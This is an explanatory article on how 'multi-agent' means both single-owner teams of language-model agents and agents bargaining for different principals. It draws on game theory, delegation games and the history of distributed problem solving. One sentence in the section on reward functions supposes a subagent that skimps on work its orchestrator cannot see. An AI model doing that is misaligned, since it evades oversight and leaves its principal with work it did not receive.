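# Two Meanings of "Multi-Agent": Teams of Language Models and Cooperation Between Agents with Conflicting Interests

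## What "multi-agent" can refer to

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment, so each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. Examples include robots that share a warehouse floor and trading programs on a stock exchange. Since 2023, the agents have usually been large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

"Multi-agent" can refer to two different arrangements. In one, a single company sets up several agents to do a job. In the other, agents that represent different people and firms meet and have to reach an agreement. Claims about one arrangement may not apply to the other, and readers can't tell from the word alone which one a writer means.

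### Agents, principals and interests

An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal over several steps. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask the user whether to look up their employer's policy, then continue with what it learns. A chatbot, by contrast, answers one question and waits for the next. Besides the model, such an agent needs instructions, tools (email, a calendar, the expense software) and an environment to run in. Agency is a matter of degree. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous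 and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line is not always clear.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for and whose preferences it is meant to serve. When a family sells its house through an estate agent, the family is the principal. In *MPAC*, a proposed standard for communication between agents, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) add that an agent is accountable to its principal, and they use this accountability to distinguish single-principal from multi-principal systems. A system is single-principal if every agent in it answers to the same principal, either directly or through an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to the others). It is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents.

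Then there is the question of how far the parties want the same thing. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the agenda of the research programme of that name, sort situations by how the parties' gains and losses line up:

- **Common interest:** whatever is better for one party is better for all. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase both want it to arrive in one piece.
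- **Mixed motives:** the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two flatmates both want a clean kitchen, and each would rather the other did the scrubbing.
- **Pure conflict:** whatever is better for one is worse for the other, as in a game of chess. Add a third player and pure conflict mostly disappears, since two of the three can usually gain by siding against the third.

Agents that want the same thing do not always have a common interest. Two runners who both want the gold medal have opposed interests because only one of them can win it, whereas members of a relay team win or lose together. Agents with a common interest can still fail. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the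 pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Neither driver had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle, and researchers call this kind of failure miscoordination, which means that the parties act incompatibly although they want the same outcome.

### One trip, booked two ways

Suppose someone wants to spend five nights in Lisbon in May, flights included.

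In version A, the customer goes to a travel company that runs three language-model agents. The planner breaks the request into pieces, starting with flights because they fix the dates, and passes them to the searcher, which queries booking sites and sends back options. The checker compares the options with the request. If it finds, for example, that the flight lands after midnight and the hotel booking starts on the wrong day, the plan goes back for another round. The company's developers set this up in an orchestration framework, which is software for defining agents, their roles and the flow of messages between them. All three agents have the same principal, the company, so none of them loses anything when the checker catches the searcher's mistake. The company may well want something different from what the customer wants, such as a hotel that pays commission, but that doesn't create a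 conflict between the agents.

In version B, the traveller's personal agent deals with an airline's agent and a hotel's agent. Suppose the traveller would pay up to €180 a night and the hotel would accept €120 rather than leave the room empty. Any price in between leaves both better off than no booking, but the hotel wants a higher price and the traveller wants a lower one. These mixed motives give each agent a reason not to reveal its limit. If the hotel's agent knew the traveller would pay €180, it would be unlikely to offer €130. The two agents may even hold out so long that the booking falls through, which neither principal wanted. This can happen without any agent malfunctioning. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

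Version B is close to happening. In August 2026 Skift, a travel trade publication, reported that Google had begun testing hotel bookings by AI agents.

An observer who saw only the models at work could not tell the two kinds of multi-agent system apart. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, covers both. Claude may direct subagents that are copies of itself. The directing copy then acts as their principal and treats what they send back as information rather than as instructions it must obey. Claude may also negotiate for one person against an agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. It should then be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

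Anthropic tried the second arrangement with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, with no human intervention once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everyone in that run, but the buyers' and sellers' agents still had conflicting interests in the price. For example, one agent asked about $75 for an old folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they settled on $65.

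The messages can be identical too. For example, an agent might write, "I can hold a room at €150 until midnight, and only two are left." If the searcher sends this to the planner, it is a report, and if it is wrong, the team has a bug. If the hotel's agent sends it to the traveller's agent, it is an offer that includes a promise and some sales pressure. The traveller's agent then has to consider whether there are really only two rooms left, and whether the hotel's agent will keep its promise if it gets a better offer before midnight.

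The clearest software example is Agent2Agent, or A2A, an open standard that Google released in April 2025 for passing tasks between agents. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), more than 150 organisations support it. The A2A Project's introductory page, *What is A2A?*, gives the example of an assistant that plans a trip by coordinating separate agents for flights, hotels, local tours and currency advice. The standard is for agents that different organisations own, and the page describes what they do as collaboration. The trip example is version A if one travel company runs all of the agents, but version B if the hotel agent works for a hotel, because "collaboration" then includes negotiating the rate.

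Qian and colleagues disagree with the A2A Project about what the standard is for. They hold that A2A assumes a single principal, because one orchestrator delegates the work and settles every doubt. Each view is partly right. A2A messages do cross company boundaries. In Ghumare's example, a planner delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has not worked with before. An agent's public description in A2A can also name the organisation that provides it. But the standard deliberately hides the other agent's model, memory and plans, and on Qian and colleagues' account it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between two principals. So both kinds of multi-agent system can use A2A, and its presence does not show which kind is running.

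The difference between the versions is whom the agents serve. But different principals' interests do not always conflict in a way that matters. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two self-driving cars have different owners, but both owners would lose so much in a collision that the small gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre barely matters. In the hotel case, the principals' interests still conflict over the price.

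### Names, research fields and evidence

The claim is that "multi-agent" refers both to teams of language models and to agents with conflicting interests, so people can read a result about the first as a result about the second. A few definitions are enough to check whether the word has both meanings. Showing that people confuse the results is harder, because it requires finding someone who relies on a team's performance as a reason to trust agents that bargain for different owners.

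The distinction matters because a team of agents that books trips without mistakes has shown only that its members can divide up work and catch each other's errors. It has not had to decide whether to believe a counterparty, how much to reveal, or what to do about a broken promise, because those questions rarely come up when all the agents have the same owner.

Writers use the same name for both versions, which is the simplest source of confusion. Anthropic's account of its Research feature, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, defines a multi-agent system as several agents "working together". *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, 2026) defines it as agents that collaborate on shared objectives. Both definitions describe version A. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) uses "multi-agentic" for version B, a simulated market in which some agents represent customers and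 others represent restaurants. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) begins with a definition that covers both versions, "multiple interacting intelligent agents", but then says such systems are efficient because the agents divide one complex task among themselves. That explanation fits the travel company's team but not a hotel and its guest, who have no joint task to divide until they have agreed on a price.

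Related terms also change meaning from paper to paper. Adimulam lists negotiation among the things that A2A governs, but the agents in question share their objectives, so "negotiation" there can only mean deciding who does what. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the "principal" is the agent that splits up the task and combines the sub-agents' answers. Qian and colleagues would call that agent an orchestrator and treat whoever it acts for as the principal. None of these usages is wrong, but they can confuse a reader who assumes a word means the same thing in every paper.

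The boundaries between research fields can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) is about AI companies that run several copies of a model on one problem, as xAI does with Grok 4 Heavy, but its title would equally suit a paper on cooperation between rival firms' agents. Dafoe and colleagues, by contrast, centre the field of Cooperative AI on what they call horizontal problems, where several principals' preferences count, although they also include situations of pure common interest in its scope.

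Research funding follows this distinction. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA in announcing a fund of up to $10m for safety problems among agents that different actors deploy. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, individually or collectively, unless it has a clear safety motivation, and explicitly lists general cooperative capabilities among the exclusions. Counting every paper on agents working together as progress on the fund's safety problems would overestimate how many people are working on them.

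The most serious confusion is treating evidence about one kind of multi-agent system as evidence about the other. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most current systems are teams under a single principal, and systems with several principals are only beginning to appear. The mistake is therefore easy to make, because most practical experience with "multi-agent systems" comes from version A.

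The two versions also call for different measurements. The travel company's team can be judged by whether it booked the trip within the budget and on the right dates. Evaluating version B also requires measuring which side did better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents that bargain over supply contracts for firms, therefore compares each agent's result with the outcome that game theory predicts for rational bargainers with private information. This comparison distinguishes an agent that creates value from one that concedes it to the other side or one that destroys it by stalling or accepting a deal worse than no deal.

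A success rate that only counts completed deals doesn't capture differences in price. In two further runs of Project Deal, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku sold the folding bicycle for $38 to the same buyer who paid $65 when Opus was selling, so the owner got $27 less. The bicycle is an extreme case, but on average Opus still got $3.64 more per item than Haiku, in a market where the median price was only $12. Participants did not notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as almost exactly equally fair.

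Even an experiment with separate principals can mislead if the agents are poor at pursuing their goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that language-model agents may look cooperative in such tests because they lack strategic skill. For example, a hotel's agent might seem cooperative because it reveals its lowest price in the first message, but the hotel would want to replace it with one that bargains better.

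## How ownership and payoffs separate a team from a mixed-motive group

The travel company's team and the traveller's dealings with the hotel differ in who owns the agents and in what each agent stands to gain. Common ownership and shared payoffs usually go together, because a company rarely has a reason to set its own agents against each other, but some groups of agents have one without the other.

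### One or many agents, one or many principals

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks from advanced AI, divides delegation into four arrangements, according to whether one or several people delegate and whether they delegate to one or several systems.

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | Personal assistant: one agent files an employee's travel receipts | Orchestrated team: a company's planner, searcher and checker book a trip |
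| **Several principals** | Shared assistant: one agent arranges meetings for a whole office | Agents of different owners: a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent settle a price |

*ARCHES* treats an institution as one principal if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to deal with it as if it were one person. It leaves open how to tell when that is so, so counting principals takes some judgement. The travel company counts as one principal as long as its managers agree on what the agents are for. If the sales department wants hotels that pay commission while customer service wants fewer complaints, an agent that takes orders from both has two principals in practice, at least until someone above them settles the disagreement.

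Deciding how many agents a system contains also takes judgement. *ARCHES* counts systems as separate if each has fast internal connections but only narrow channels to the others. By that test, two copies of the same model that exchange short text messages are two agents. Calling the team one agent would hide the work of dividing the task and deciding how much freedom each part should have.

A personal assistant may not serve just one person for long. If it works well, other people will want some control over it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers can also sell copies, and competitors can build their own.

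### One assistant, several users

In a shared assistant only one agent acts, so it has to settle conflicts between users in its own decision, with no other agent to bargain with. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes that decision as a weighted sum. For each possible action a, the agent works out how well the action serves each user i, written Uᵢ(a), and multiplies this by a priority weight wᵢ, which someone has to choose because the formula does not supply it. The agent then picks the action with the largest total, Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), among those allowed by rules such as a ban on revealing salaries to anyone outside the personnel department.

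Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on office tasks. In one, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks for help continuing it, and the model is supposed to follow the executive, who ranks higher. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Conflict may not fully explain such gaps. Even when a single user made the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on those from the conflict cases (66.5%) than on those from the compatible cases (87.3%), which suggests that some of the conflict-case requests were simply harder.

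A shared assistant also holds one user's secrets while it talks to another. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting confidential information fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth.

In the most informative test, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited everyone, first by dealing with each participant and then by dealing with one organiser who answered from the participants' calendars. Using a single organiser raised the success rate by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models tested this way. When everyone's availability was known from the start, GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4%. Because the calendars and constraints were the same both times, most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of several people. The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison, because they fell by 3 to 28 points when the researchers used a weaker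 model to play the participants.

### Why counting owners does not measure conflict

In the meeting test, the number of principals who spoke changed, but the conflict between their calendars did not. The conflict can also change while the number of principals stays the same. A company that trains a chess program against a copy of itself owns both players, yet their interests are completely opposed. Separate owners can also want much the same thing, as when the two car owners both mainly want to avoid a collision.

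Ownership matters because it determines who can change the agents' goals. The chess company owns both copies, so it could start rewarding them for long and interesting games. Neither the traveller nor the hotel can change the goals of the other's agent.

### One reward function or one for each agent

Researchers who study planning describe a team with a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means that the agents may not see the whole situation. The model dates from 2000. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, build it from these parts:

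- **States:** the ways things may really stand, such as which flights and rooms are free.
- **Actions:** what each agent can do, such as running a search or booking a room.
- **Transition probabilities**, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ): how likely each next state s′ is, given the present state s and the actions of all m agents.
- **Observations:** what each agent may see, with a probability for every combination.
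- **A reward function**, R(s, a₁, …, aₘ): one number for each state and combination of actions, which counts for the whole team.

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has seen so far into its next action. The task is to find a set of policies, one for each agent, that maximizes the expected total of R over a given number of steps.

Researchers model agents with different interests using a partially observable stochastic game, which has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP except that each agent i has its own reward function, Rᵢ. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N, so a team is a game in which every agent has the same payoff.

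The best joint plan is well defined when all the agents share one reward function. If their reward functions differ, a plan that is best for one agent may be poor for another, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Reward functions can also differ without creating a conflict. For example, if one agent's reward is always twice the other's plus five, both agents rank every plan in the same order and still have a common interest.

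The travel company's developers give the agents instructions in ordinary language instead of writing down a reward function R. The Dec-POMDP describes the team well only if the agents pursue the company's goal. A subagent that skimps on work its orchestrator cannot see doesn't fit the model, even though it has the same owner as the other agents.

### When a team amounts to one decision-maker

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to the team model. They assume that all members share one reward function and have no private goals. They prove that if messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and without errors, and can include everything a member has observed, a team can do no better than to have every member truthfully report everything it sees.

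The proof starts with a team whose members may keep quiet or even lie to each other, and which earns an expected reward of K. Suppose the members report everything instead. Each of them then knows what all the others have observed, so it can work out which messages the old team would have sent and what each member would have done in response. The new team can take the same actions and also earn K. Full honesty therefore never does worse, and it may do better because the members have more information.

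Once everyone reports everything, all the members know the same things. Their joint plan is a rule that gives each of them an action based on this shared information. A single decision-maker who received all the observations and controlled all the actions could follow the same rule, so for planning purposes the travel company's three agents can be treated as one agent with three sets of tools.

The proof works because K is a single number that matters equally to every agent. When agents have separate rewards, one can gain by lying even if the lie reduces the total. For example, the traveller's agent has a reason to hide its limit from the hotel's agent. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on how learning agents can come to cooperate, notes that the same incentive can arise whenever agents' preferences conflict.

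Honesty alone would not make the traveller's and the hotel's agents a single decision-maker either. Even if they knew each other's limits, they would still have to choose a price between €120 and €180. They could let a mediator choose by maximising a weighted sum of their gains, as a shared assistant does. But with equal weights every price in the range gives the same total gain of €60, and with unequal weights the favoured side gets the whole gain. The two sides need some idea of a fair split, and Baumann warns that negotiations can fail because each side sincerely uses a different one.

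A similar reduction holds for many teams of language models. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers teams in which every agent is the same model with different instructions and tools. One copy of the model, playing each role in turn, produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities if three conditions hold:

- The tools behave the same way whenever they get the same input.
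- The choice of who acts next depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' output.
- The model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both set-ups use the same random numbers.

The paper also reports tests on seven benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and travel planning. A single agent did about as well as the team and cost less, because it did not have to process the shared text again for each role. Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The saving disappears in teams that mix different models, because one model cannot reuse another's stored computations.

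This result doesn't depend on rewards, so one model could in principle also play both the hotel's agent and the traveller's. But in the paper's single-agent version, each new role sees the whole conversation, including the instructions for earlier roles. The model would see the traveller's €180 limit when writing the hotel's reply, so a sensible traveller would not agree to the arrangement.

### Why common interest is not easy

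If the agents cannot talk freely, planning becomes very hard even when they want exactly the same thing. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best plan for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, which multiplies with each unit added to the problem's size, and "complete" means that the planning problem is as hard as any in the class. No method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately (polynomial time), and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Pynadath and Tambe show that free communication makes the team's problem only as hard as planning for a single agent with incomplete information, which is PSPACE-complete and so probably easier.

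The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, with rules about which tile patterns may lie side by side. Each of two agents privately learns one position on the floor and has to name a pattern for it. The pair loses a point if their answers break the rules, for example by giving two patterns for the same position or clashing patterns for neighbouring ones. Neither agent has any reason to deceive the other. But since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of never losing a point only if they agree in advance on a design for the whole floor that follows the rules, and the floor can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit.

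The problem is harder still when there is no limit on the number of steps. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that it is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, although one can get as close to the best as desired. Giving the team a definite goal to reach doesn't make the problem easier, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). The problem drops to NP-complete, a much lower level of difficulty, if each agent's actions and observations are independent of the others' and the agents' observations together reveal the full state.

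*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) still defines the Dec-POMDP with one reward function and agents that cannot explicitly share information. Teams of language models have an advantage because they can write to each other, but each agent has to process the text it receives. The hardness results also concern worst cases, and booking a trip is unlikely to be one.

### A worked example: checking each other's facts

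Two agents are each writing a report, and each can check one doubtful fact for the other. Checking lowers the checker's payoff by 1, for instance because it uses computing time, and raises the other agent's payoff by 3. The table lists agent 1's payoff first, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 checks | Agent 2 does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 checks** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 does not check** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

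Suppose each agent counts only its own payoff. If agent 2 checks, agent 1 gets 3 by not checking and 2 by checking. If agent 2 doesn't check, agent 1 gets 0 by not checking and −1 by checking. Not checking is better either way, so it dominates for agent 1, and likewise for agent 2. Each gets 0, though each would have got 2 if both had checked. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. Greed for the 3 and fear of the −1 both push the agents towards not checking.

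Now suppose both agents try to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The total is 4 if both check, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Whatever the other agent does, checking adds 2 to the total, so checking dominates. The actions and individual payoffs are the same as before, and only what each agent tries to maximize has changed.

There are also cases in between. Suppose each agent values an outcome at its own payoff plus w times the other's. Checking lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does, so an agent prefers to check when −1 + 3w > 0, or w > 1/3. So agents can prefer to check even if they care less about each other than about themselves. In general, w must exceed the helper's loss divided by the other agent's gain.

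A developer who owns both agents can accidentally create this dilemma by scoring each agent on its own report. The developer can fix this without anyone else's consent by scoring both agents on the total, which sets w to 1.

The problem is harder when two firms own one agent each. Suppose each firm can set its agent's weight to 0 or 1. If both choose 1, both agents check and each firm gets 2. But if one firm then switches to 0, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. If the other firm has chosen 0, a firm gets 0 by also choosing 0 and −1 by choosing 1. These are the same payoffs as in the table, so each firm prefers a selfish agent whatever the other does.

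The firms may still come to cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can check today in the hope that the other will check tomorrow. An authority over both firms could also impose a fine of more than 1 for failing to check, which would make checking the better choice in every case. Baumann tested a version of this with simple learning agents and a planning agent that learned to hand out rewards and penalties. The learners came to cooperate in several two-player dilemmas. In some of these, they kept cooperating after Baumann removed the planner, while in others cooperation depended on continued intervention.

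### Failing without a conflict

Identical payoffs remove the temptation to exploit the other agent, but the agents can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents must each choose A or B without talking. Each gets 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. They agree that the best outcome is for both to choose A.

Each agent's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. An agent that thinks the other will choose A with probability p gets 4p on average by choosing A and 3(1 − p) by choosing B, so it should choose A only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. If both agents expect B, perhaps because they have always used it, both will choose B and neither can gain by switching alone. If one expects A and the other expects B, they will choose differently and get nothing. This is the same miscoordination seen in the simulated drivers trained on opposite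 traffic rules.

A message would solve the problem here. An agent that writes "I'll choose A" has no reason to lie, so the other can believe it. In the fact-checking dilemma, "I'll check your fact" is much less credible, because even a sender who doesn't plan to check wants the other agent to do so.

### Delegation games

Both examples leave out the principals, but *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) includes them. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals, and the two sets may differ.

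Their example is two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or a road along the beach. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does (3 rather than 2, or 6 rather than 0), so both take it and get 3. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2. Deciding which car takes the motorway by a coin toss that both can see would therefore give each an expected 4, provided that they kept to the result.

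That is a failure of cooperation. A failure of control is also possible: a car might take the motorway although its passenger would rather see the sea. Sourbut and colleagues divide both kinds of failure into a question of alignment, or how similar the preferences are, and a question of capability, or how well the agents act on them. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exact opposites. The researchers first convert both sets of payoffs to a common scale, because doubling every payoff would not change any choice.
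- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best possible reply, given what the other agents do.
- **Collective alignment** compares the agents' preferences with one another, and is 1 only if they are identical.
- **Collective capability** reflects how far the agents rise above the worst result of self-interested play, towards the best total they could reach. It does not matter whether they manage this through promises, messages, norms or institutions.

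Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. Whatever values three of them have, there are games in which the fourth takes any value. So even if a developer makes an agent perfectly loyal, that doesn't show how well it will work with other people's agents.

In the fact-checking dilemma, both principals get 0 instead of 2 even if each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and never makes a mistake. Individual payoffs run from −1 to 3, so the loss is half the range. If a check were worth 99 instead of 3, each principal would lose 98 out of a range of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full range, even when the game has only one equilibrium. They also construct games in which the agents have nearly the same preferences, with collective alignment approaching 1, and self-interested play still loses almost everything.

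Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, which is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. In simplified form:

loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − C) × (w* − w₀)] + D

M grows as the agents' preferences move away from their principals', and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. w₀ is the agents' worst average payoff in any equilibrium, wₑ is their worst if they also make mistakes, and w* is the best they could achieve. C is collective capability. The first part of the bracket is therefore the loss from individual mistakes, and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate. Better control reduces M without changing the loss from failing to cooperate, and better cooperation does not change M.

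The last term, D, covers errors in how the agents weigh their principals' interests against each other. Suppose two hotel guests both want the only late checkout, which is worth 5 to the first and 3 to the second. The first guest's agent scores it as 5, but the second guest's agent uses a scale ten times larger and scores it as 30. Each agent is still perfectly aligned, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves a guest's preferences unchanged. But if the agents cooperate by maximising the sum of their own scores, the checkout goes to the guest who values it less. Perfect control and perfect cooperation guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. Reaching the best total also requires the agents to weigh the principals' interests correctly.

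The theorem gives a guarantee, so a low score on one measure does not make a bad outcome certain. A car with the wrong goal may happen to take the road its passenger prefers. In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, the principals' average payoff rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy in such small games.

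The measures would be harder to use on real systems. Preferences are fairly easy to estimate from a sample of outcomes and payoffs, but capabilities are not, because estimating them requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but did not. The method Sourbut and colleagues propose requires observing the agents acting both separately and together. Their model also gives every principal exactly one agent, so in its present form it applies to the traveller and the hotel but not to an orchestrated team or a shared assistant.

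## What the terms meant before language models

In the early 1980s, most people who built groups of cooperating programs called their work distributed problem solving, which meant designing agents to solve a problem together. "Multi-agent systems" was at first the name of a smaller line of research on agents that each pursue their own goals. By 1994, two researchers in the field were complaining that people used "multi-agent" for both.

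### Contract Net

Computers that share work need a way to match each task with a machine that is free and suited to it. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed doing this the way firms award contracts. A machine with a task to assign acts as manager and announces the task to the others. Machines that could do it send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder. A contractor can also split its task and contract out the parts, which makes it a manager too.

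Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Machine 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it announces a signal-gathering task. The announcement gives the machine's position, limits bidding to machines with sensors in the same area, and sets a deadline. It also requires each bid to include the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. Machine 42's bid lists three sensors, two of one type and one of another. Machine 25 awards Machine 42 the contract and instructs it to use the two sensors of the same type.

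Managers and machines with sensors choose each other by different criteria. A machine picks the nearest manager, because a short distance means fewer communication problems. It waits until just before the deadline to bid, in case a closer manager appears. A manager picks machines that give it several kinds of sensor spread over its area. Smith calls the exchange a negotiation because information flows both ways, each side evaluates it from its own perspective, and a contract requires each to choose the other. But the two sides do not haggle, and a bid contains no price. A machine bids without weighing what it would gain. Winning a contract earns it nothing, so it has no reason to exaggerate what its sensors can do.

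That was a deliberate choice. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 report by Davis and Smith, compares such a system with a network in which one machine runs the payroll, another takes orders and another controls an industrial process. Because those machines already have their own jobs, connecting them can cause political as well as technical disputes, and cooperation means compromise. In distributed problem solving, the designers start from nothing with a single task in mind, so they can build machines that are "perfectly willing to accommodate one another" and concentrate on making them an effective team. Davis also described Contract Net as a framework for "orchestrating" problem solvers, more than forty years before developers began to build orchestration frameworks for language models.

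### The benevolence assumption

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) objected that nearly everyone in the field relied on what they called the benevolent agent assumption. Under this assumption, agents help each other whenever they can, handing over data and carrying out tasks on request without needing a reason of their own. They argued that research based on it can't handle most interactions between intelligent agents with different goals.

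One of Rosenschein and Genesereth's examples is an automated secretary that must represent its owner's wishes when arranging meetings with other secretaries, human or automated. Another is self-driving military vehicles. Vehicles from two allied armies may have different goals, and even enemies may both gain by avoiding a fight for the moment. The last example is a group of robots building a space station. The robots share an overall goal, but their separate tasks can clash when fuel runs low or an object drifts away. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggested that the robots could negotiate over such clashes, so they already saw a use for bargaining methods inside a team.

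In their model, each agent chooses a move to fall back on and, at the same time, submits a list of the joint outcomes it would accept. Any outcome that appears on every list can become the deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one, and the agents must carry it out. If there are none, each agent makes its fallback move. In the hotel room example, the traveller's agent might list every price up to €180, the most the traveller would pay, and the hotel's agent might list every price from €120, the least the hotel would accept. The arbiter would then pick a price between €120 and €180.

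Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that it is always rational for an agent to list its favourite outcome, because doing so loses it nothing and may get it that outcome if the others have listed it too. They also showed that if the agents assume the others' lists are rational and already fixed, each has a rational list that leaves out any outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. Earlier work had failed to establish a similar result because its agents could not communicate and so had no way to settle on one of several good outcomes.

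The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of bargaining. Promises are binding, so the hotel's agent cannot drop the traveller for a better offer, and the arbiter settles the price instead of the agents arguing over it. The agents still have a reason to hide their limits. The traveller's agent could list only prices up to €130 in the hope of a cheaper room, but then the two lists might no longer overlap.

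### Three tests for a team

In 1994 Rosenschein returned to the subject with Edmund Durfee in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*. They complained that people now applied "multi-agent system" to anything made of interacting parts, from groups of people to clusters of rules in a program. An upcoming conference on multi-agent systems even listed distributed artificial intelligence, the parent field, as one of its topics. To restore the narrower meaning, they considered three tests for distinguishing multi-agent systems from distributed problem solving, but found a weakness in each.

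**Benevolence.** The agents in distributed problem solving want to help each other whenever possible, as in Contract Net. But willing agents can still get in each other's way. An important task may go unclaimed because the only suitable agent is busy with a task that others could have done. Durfee and Rosenschein compare this to people who fall over each other while trying to help.

Agents might be benevolent because they all value the same result. In the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a well-known project of the time, sensing stations combined their local maps of vehicle movements into one. But it is hard to decide how specific the shared goal must be. Competitors in a tournament all want it to take place, but each wants to win. In Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, agents represented the two sides in a labour negotiation. Both sides wanted a contract but ranked the possible contracts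 very differently. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent are in the same position, since both want a booking.

**One central designer.** A single designer would normally give the agents a common goal and make them helpful, so agents that pass this test would normally pass the other two. But it is unclear how much the designer has to decide. Suppose a legislature sets rules that every agent must obey, but lets agents with all sorts of plans come and go. The legislature has designed part of every agent, yet the agents may share little beyond obeying the law.

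The designer test also misclassifies Anthropic's Project Deal, in which one company set up all the agents but each bargained for a different employee. Counting principals, the people the agents act for, classifies it correctly.

Durfee and Rosenschein concluded that there is no clear boundary between the two kinds of system. The more the agents' goals and designs have in common, the more the system resembles distributed problem solving. They also concluded that watching the agents may not reveal which kind of system it is. Agents with the same goal can distract each other or work at cross purposes, so an observer could mistake a badly coordinated team for a group of rivals. Telling them apart requires examining the agents' internal goals or knowing how the system came about.

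### Three views of the two fields

All three tests belong to the view that distributed problem solving is a special case of multi-agent systems. Durfee and Rosenschein described two other views of how the fields relate and left their colleagues to decide which was right.

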